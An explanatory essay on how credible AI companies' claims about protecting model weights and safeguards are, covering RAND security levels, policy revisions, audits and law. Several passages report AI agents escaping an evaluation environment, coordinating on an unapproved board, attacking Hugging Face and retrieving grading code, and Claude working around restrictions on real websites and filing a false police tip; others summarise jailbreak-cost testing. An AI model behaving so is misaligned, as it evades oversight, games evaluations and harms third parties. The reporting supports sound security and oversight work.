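AI companies' networks change faster than most, and they hold model weights, which a thief can copy completely. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its owner's restrictions. A company that wants to keep terrorists from using its model must therefore guard the weights as well as limit what ordinary users can get the model to do.

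*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said about their security and safeguards. Until about May 2025, the companies argued that their models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. By August, all four accepted that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. After that, their case for safety depended on their security and safeguards working.

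### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides a common scale for claims about how secure model weights are. The report sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
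| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

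*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Even SL5 does not guarantee protection, since the 2026 paper *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the world's most capable institutions.

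A company that says it meets SL3 is specifying the attacker it can resist, a team of ten people with $1 million, which most security claims don't do. But the company hasn't said how long the claim will hold, and what such a team can do changes as its tools improve. Companies seldom state a level at all. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on guarding data centres and model weights, gave his own estimate because the real levels weren't public.

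The levels also cover only model weights. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed a separate five-level scale for the techniques and know-how behind a model, which someone can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. The files Linwei Ding took from Google contained this kind of knowledge. A company could lose much of what a competitor would need to build a similar model and still truthfully say that nobody has stolen its weights.

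### What the four companies said in 2025

The table gives the companies' positions in August 2025, mostly as Stein-Perlman reported them.

| Company | Claim about its weights | Attackers covered | Exclusions | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Highly protected" against most attackers | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, untargeted state attacks | State programmes that target it, about ten similarly resourced groups, employees who can get access to certain systems | A published standard and a list of planned controls |
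| OpenAI | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing substantive |
| Google DeepMind | Meets SL2 | Those in RAND's SL2 | Anyone more capable | None |
| xAI | Its security is sufficient to prevent theft | "A motivated non-state actor" | States | None |

Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's claim entirely credible, despite the lack of evidence, because it was so modest. He thought the models of the time needed stronger security than the claim described, at SL3, to keep criminals from stealing and publishing them. The claim therefore implied to the public that a criminal syndicate might succeed in stealing a model.

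xAI's claim was much bolder. Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees are motivated non-state actors, so taken literally, xAI was claiming at least SL3. Stein-Perlman called this very implausible, since even Google didn't claim as much and xAI had given no reason to think its security was better than its competitors'. He also noted that on the day xAI made the claim, news came out that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. That accident concerned users' data and doesn't show that anyone could have reached the weights, but it's hard to square with unusually careful security.

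OpenAI's claim can hardly be wrong, because "sufficiently" has no agreed meaning and OpenAI named no attacker. Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI's actual security level was slightly above SL2. A year later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI said it had stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls to suit such a model. This is more informative than the 2025 statement, but readers still cannot tell from the increase in testing which attackers the controls would stop.

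The companies had said less about future security. In 2025 only Anthropic aimed to protect later models from states. Google DeepMind planned to reach at most SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI had said nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reserved the right to do less if competitors did less. Stein-Perlman expected companies to abandon their stronger plans because of the cost.

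### Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders

Anthropic's claim was the most detailed of the four, and Anthropic narrowed it just before it had to meet it. The wording is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. A model that crosses certain thresholds must have "ASL-3" security. (ASL is Anthropic's own scale and doesn't match RAND's.)

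The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security covers, but a footnote excludes many of them. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The definition depends only on access, so a junior researcher with no hacking skills counts as sophisticated if she is allowed to request it.

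The previous wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's version history, where Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision". The new wording took effect on 14 May 2025, only six weeks after the previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. It described this as a precaution, which the policy allows when Anthropic is not sure a model needs the higher standard.

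#### What critics said

Stein-Perlman presumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard. The timing supports him, and only Anthropic could easily show otherwise. But the change may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too inconvenient to keep, or it may have concluded after a late review that the old wording promised something it had never intended.

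His other objection is that outsiders can hack an employee and use her access. Anthropic says it is protected against organised cybercrime groups, but its policy doesn't make clear whether a theft through a hijacked researcher's account would count against that claim. Anthropic could say that the thief was a criminal group, which the standard covers, or that the theft came through a sophisticated insider, which the standard excludes. People should settle that kind of question before a theft, because afterwards the company has a strong reason to say the standard excluded it.

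How much the exclusion matters depends mostly on how many people it covers. One critic thought it would naturally apply to 50 to 100 people, but understood a broader reading to take in 2,000 to 3,000. With the 0.1% yearly risk per person from the earlier example of a stolen file, the chance that an attacker gets at least one insider's access is

- 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10% for 100 people;
- 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95% for 3,000 people.

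"Minor revision" might be a fair description with 100 people, but with 3,000 it would be badly misleading unless other controls, such as requiring a second employee's approval, stopped a single compromised person from taking anything.

Critics also worried about losing an internal check. An employee who understands computers can judge the company's security by asking whether she could steal the weights. If she concludes that she could, the old policy gave her grounds to complain that Anthropic was breaking its word, but now Anthropic can reply that the policy doesn't cover theft by someone like her.

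#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that the change added little risk because theft was not the main danger from models at this level. It said that an amateur trying to make a weapon is more likely to misuse the public version of a model than to steal its weights. It also said that the other ability that would trigger ASL-3, automating the work of a junior AI researcher, is dangerous for reasons that don't depend on theft. Theft by people who need access for their work is very hard to stop, Anthropic argued, and the company has its own commercial reasons to vet them and limit their number. In the footnote, Anthropic promises further protection as it prepares for higher levels.

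These are fair reasons for choosing a lower standard, but they are less convincing about the consequences of a theft, because stolen weights may not stay with the thief. A competitor or a spy could steal them for commercial reasons and then sell them or store them carelessly, and the weights could then reach the amateur. Stein-Perlman notes that the companies avoided discussing this possibility.

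Anthropic deserves some credit for writing down what its claim excluded. None of the other three companies gave critics enough detail to have this argument. But anyone who read only the phrase "highly protected against most attackers" would not learn that the claim excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic's published evidence has a similar gap between plans and results. In October 2024 the company described controls it intended to have, including approval by several people before anyone gets access to weights, research tools that don't expose the weights directly, and fake weights as bait for intruders. It called these descriptions non-binding. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to "develop plans" for audits and for independent testing by expert red teams, but the company could have a plan for an audit and still fail it.

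#### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic restructured its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with reports that estimate the risk from its models. The latest version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July and contains rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access.

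In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, one of the people at Anthropic behind the change expected some readers to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". The blogger thezvi was upset, and wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also found that the new reports still relied largely on what Anthropic said about itself.

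The rewrite has mixed effects for someone assessing Anthropic's security. Outsiders can check a promise to meet a fixed standard, as the argument over insiders showed. A risk report can contain better evidence, but only if someone independent of Anthropic tests its claims.

### What happened in 2026

No theft of weights from any of these four companies is publicly known. That is better than the alternative, but it is weak evidence. The 16 months between August 2025 and December 2026 amount to about 5.3 years of experience across the four companies. By the earlier calculation for breach-free years, this is compatible with a yearly chance of theft of up to

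1 − 0.05^(1/5.3) ≈ 43%

per company, even if every theft comes to light. Some might not. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, and a spy agency would have no reason to announce its success. Several embarrassing events did become public in 2026, and they tested different claims.

#### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 people without authorisation gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. Anthropic had failed to limit the model to the people it had approved.

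The unauthorised access would count against the claim about weights only if the intruders had copied the weights or could have. The difference matters because a company can cut off an unauthorised user once it notices her, but it can't recall stolen weights. While she has access, though, she may get much of the benefit of stealing them, and a few days may be enough if she wants the model's help with one cyberattack.

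#### OpenAI's agents leave an evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

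The agents also reached OpenAI's own systems. *AI #195* by thezvi (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

These events showed that OpenAI was wrong to judge the environment isolated. Isolation is a security claim, though an unusual one because the attacker starts inside. Defenders of American weapons made a similar mistake when they thought a weapon without an internet connection was hard to reach.

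The isolation failure weakens the case for OpenAI's security in general, even though it was not a theft of weights and the grading code was presumably easier to reach than weights should be. A thief has to send the weights out of the network, so a company that is wrong about which of its machines can reach the outside should be less confident that it can stop a theft. An agent that can run commands on research computers also has much the same access as an employee with an account there, a kind of attacker that RAND puts at SL3.

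OpenAI's first repairs weren't enough. It announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Continual testing is better than assuming that an environment is isolated. The fast shutdown helps only after someone notices a problem, and the message board suggests that noticing was the harder part.

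#### Anthropic's models act on real websites

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, says the model had in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

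Those evaluations had internet access, so this failure was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had relied on the model to stay within limits on an open connection, and sometimes the model didn't. The events tested whether Anthropic could control and monitor its own models, and they provide almost no evidence about whether a criminal could steal the weights.

The monitoring was slow in at least one case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called unacceptable. Anthropic may also be slow to notice a careful intruder, although it probably monitors the systems that hold its model weights more closely.

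These problems were common. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security. These organisations employ some of the people who know most about what AI agents can do, yet they misjudged how well they could confine those agents.

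### What it costs to get past safeguards

Besides claiming to guard their models' weights, the companies say that their safeguards stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help. In July 2026, outsiders tested this claim on one model from each of the four companies. The non-profit FAR.AI describes the work in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

FAR.AI's researchers split known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards) into parts and built a tool that recombined them into a vast range of attacks. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical or cyber attacks. For each model, they estimated how much an attacker using this tool would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

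| Model | Company | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The most expensive models to break cost at least 240 times as much as the cheapest. Some successful attacks used parts that anyone could find with a search engine in about fifteen minutes. A terrorist can choose the easiest model to break, so the high cost of breaking Claude protects the public less than it seems as long as a comparable model can be broken for $58.

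The ranking also fits what the companies had published a year earlier. In 2025, Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence for their safeguards, that Google DeepMind had given almost none, and that xAI's claims were dubious. (xAI had said that its model answered only 1% of harmful requests even under a jailbreak.) The two companies that gave decent evidence are the two whose models resisted attack. With four companies, this match had a one in six chance of occurring by luck, so it is only a hint that a company's willingness to publish evidence is related to how well its safeguards work.

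The $14,000 figure is not a guarantee, because FAR.AI tested only a selection of attacks, held some back, and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. In February 2026, AISI had already announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The models have changed since then, but a patient expert could well succeed where FAR.AI's tool failed. The figures also apply only to people who use a model through its owner, not to anyone who has stolen the weights.

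### Why a judgment from 2025 may have expired

A company's judgment of its security could have been correct in August 2025 and be wrong today, even if the company has changed nothing. A result AISI published in December 2026 shows how quickly this can happen.

AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger protections than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models, none of which had human help:

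| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the four leading models that FAR.AI tested in July. An owner who had used it to attack this network would have seen the attack fail, but a few months later attacks on the same network succeeded every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He and his colleagues had designed the network to be hard for AI models and knew more than almost anyone about what those models could do.

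Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, but those conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. A model that spends 15 hours exploring a real company's network might set off an alarm, and AI companies presumably protect their weights better than ordinary businesses protect their files. The test therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could steal an AI company's weights.

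It does show a large change in a short time. In April the best result on an easier AISI network was from Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. Another evaluator, Irregular, found a similar jump on different tasks. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any in the hardest category.

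AI cyber capability has grown faster than forecasters expected. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too. Over the 16 months after August 2025, the slower rate implies that tasks became 2^(16/8) = 4 times as long, and the faster one implies about 11 times. If the faster rate held, a security team that planned for the slower one would face more capable attackers than it had prepared for, even though it had followed the best published estimate.

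#### The same attacker with better tools

At the median cost of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs, the $10,000 available to an attacker at RAND's SL2 would now pay for about 60 attacks on a network like Zero Energy. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. A company's claim to meet SL2 can therefore describe very different amounts of protection in 2025 and 2026, depending on whether the company assumes that the attacker has a current AI model.

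Suppose a company correctly judged in 2025 that a criminal group had a 10% chance of stealing its weights. If AI makes each hour of the group's work ten times as productive, the earlier model of penetration testing puts its chance at

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

unless the company has strengthened its defences in the meantime. (The tenfold gain is only an illustration.)

Safeguards on the public models slow this down, since most criminals can't easily use GPT-6.2 Astra as AISI did. But AISI found that models whose weights anyone can download were performing about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the gap may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability.

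Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and OpenAI can attack its own network with a new model months before outsiders get it. AISI has already used leading models to check its research platform for setup mistakes. But in September 2026 an official at the National Cyber Security Centre argued that defenders can't yet put AI to work as freely as attackers can. Martin, who reports this argument, adds that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

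By December the centre's tone was more urgent. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that progress in AI has changed the risks they face. An AI company whose last thorough security assessment dates from 2025 should therefore have it repeated using a model at least as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, with the model's safeguards off and the company's own security team trying to catch the intruder.

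## What outside checks add to an AI company's own claim

This example uses invented numbers to show how much evidence a company's claim to be secure provides. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI company is secure, meaning that a capable criminal group would probably fail to steal its model weights. Suppose also that 90% of secure companies would say they are secure, and 80% of insecure ones would too, because they are mistaken or don't want to lose customers.

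Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 are secure and 270 of those say so. The other 700 are insecure, and 560 of those say they are secure. So 270 of the 830 companies making the claim are correct, or about 33%. Hearing the claim raises the reader's estimate that a company is secure by less than three percentage points.

Now suppose a capable outside team attacks the company instead, and such attacks fail against 90% of secure companies and 30% of insecure ones. They would fail against 270 secure companies and 210 insecure ones, so a company that survives has a 270 / 480 ≈ 56% chance of being secure.

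In general,

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of secure companies that would produce this evidence / share of insecure companies that would)

The odds start at 3 to 7. The company's statement multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.1, and the failed attack multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Evidence | Secure companies | Insecure companies | Chance of being secure afterwards |
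|---|---|---|---|
| The company says it is secure | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| It says so where false claims are very costly | 90% | 30% | 56% |
| It declines to say | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| A weak attack fails | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| A capable attack fails | 90% | 30% | 56% |
| A very capable attack fails | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| A capable attack succeeds | 10% | 70% | 6% |

The strength of evidence that a company is secure depends mostly on what share of insecure companies would produce the same evidence. If an outside attack would fail against 80% of insecure companies, its failure deserves no more weight than a press release. A company's own statement could be worth as much as withstanding a capable attack if the consequences of lying or carelessness deterred most insecure companies from making it.

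The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. A reader might think there is a 5% chance that a company's system can resist the most capable states. The failed attack would then raise that estimate only to about 14%, even if the attackers were as good as a state's.

Companies can also weaken the evidence by choosing what to publish. Suppose a company hires five capable teams to attack its system and announces only that one of them failed. If each team independently has a 70% chance of breaking an insecure system, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. At least one team is almost certain to fail against a secure system, so the announcement raises a reader's confidence that the system is secure from 30% to only 34%. Before relying on a favourable report, a reader therefore needs to know whether the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

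### What auditors can establish with different access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they could establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice |
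| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | Risks across all relevant systems and procedures, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

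Auditors' access could include a model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company uses its computers, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Higher assurance levels would require more access. Only AAL-4 would rule out serious deception, so an auditor at a lower level could examine a well-protected system without learning that the company also kept copies of the weights on a badly protected one.

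Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: theft of models, deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as addiction. But their levels grade access and scope, and an auditor who has excellent access but doesn't attack the system can miss what a red team would find. Several of them work for organisations that test or assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing, but that doesn't make their distinctions less useful.

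A test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 shows how little auditors can conclude from limited access. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to set one. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. It said a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from the company.

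### Scoring the companies' written promises

Outsiders can check what a company has promised without special access. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

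Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from not promising things that another company had already promised.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
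| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks, including security against theft | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The largest gap was in governance, where companies could borrow practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their promises in revisions without a clear justification.

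The criteria behind Anthropic's 34% score measure whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether anyone keeps it. The score therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic has a third of the security it needs. A company could promise little and still guard its weights well. Scoring also involves judgment, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study, so its score may be out of date.

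Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for an auditor to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she recommends that outsiders spend less effort on verifying these claims and more on investigating the risks and publishing what they find. Security claims that don't name an attacker, such as OpenAI's in 2025, are also too imprecise to check.

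### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

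#### The October review

The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Among them are that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic has missed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other forms of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described the review as relatively lightweight. Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

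The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

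Anthropic's conclusion may have been right even though much of its supporting argument was weak. This matters because an argument that models can't do much harm gets weaker as models become more capable, while an argument based on good safeguards might hold for longer.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report couldn't have discovered this themselves. They still can't see the examples, but METR's judgment gives them reason to trust the monitoring less.

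The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic deserves less weight than their criticism. Suppose, again for illustration, that METR would agree with 90% of companies whose risk really is low and, because its methods might miss the problem, with 70% of companies whose risk is higher. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic's risk was low should raise that only to about 36% after learning that METR agreed. METR's criticism of the monitoring is harder to dismiss, because METR based it on Anthropic's own examples and Anthropic could have blocked it.

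None of this establishes how hard it would be to steal Anthropic's weights. The risk report lists weight security among the measures that could block a misaligned model, so the two subjects overlap a little. But Jurkovic and colleagues judged the danger from the models themselves, and a company that watches its models well could still be bad at keeping out spies.

#### What more access changed

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

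METR had much more access for its next assessment. Staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

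METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews. This could be because Anthropic judges these risks well or because METR accepts its conclusions too readily. The miscounted answer and the doubts about monitoring suggest that METR reads critically, but there is no record of outcomes to check either organization's judgments against.

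### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law doesn't require the company to hire an auditor. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is unclear.

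By making false promises more expensive, this law should make a company's statements better evidence. But a company can avoid fines by promising less or using vaguer words, and the low scores in the framework study suggest that companies have plenty of room to be vague.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, it must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also have qualified independent evaluators test its models, with some exceptions, such as when it searches for evaluators and can't find any.

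The European code calls for more outside testing than the Californian law, and naming the attackers fixes one of the most common omissions in security claims. But testing what a model can do is different from trying to steal the model, and neither set of rules requires companies to publish the results of an outside attack on the systems that hold their models' weights.

Some companies have voluntarily made further promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also said in the announcement that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its right to veto METR's reports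 but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A favourable report is more credible when Anthropic can't veto it, for the reason given in the example of the five attack teams.

### Objections to outside checks

#### Openness can help attackers

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. For example, a detailed account of how testers reached a model's weights would help someone trying to steal them. The usual solution is to show the confidential details to an auditor, who publishes only conclusions.

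But an outside auditor also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

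Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive even for them. Keeping the material on the premises avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen, but each auditor with access is another insider who could be bribed or hacked.

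Cotra argues that if evaluators keep their evidence confidential and publish only a verdict, nobody outside can tell whether they investigated well. She wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it and companies can't get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. For a security test, a reasonable compromise would be to publish who attacked, what access they started with, how long they spent and whether they succeeded, but keep the attack route secret at least until the company has closed it. The published details would let readers estimate how often the attack would have failed against an insecure company, with little harm to the defenders.

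#### Auditors may be dependent or unskilled

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

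Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the eleven-week assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. That avoids the problem Anderson found with laboratories paid by the vendors they evaluate, but friendship can bias people too. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have more authority because a bank can't dismiss them when it dislikes their findings. METR's main leverage is that people would notice if Anthropic ended its access, which might embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't force it to do anything.

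To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

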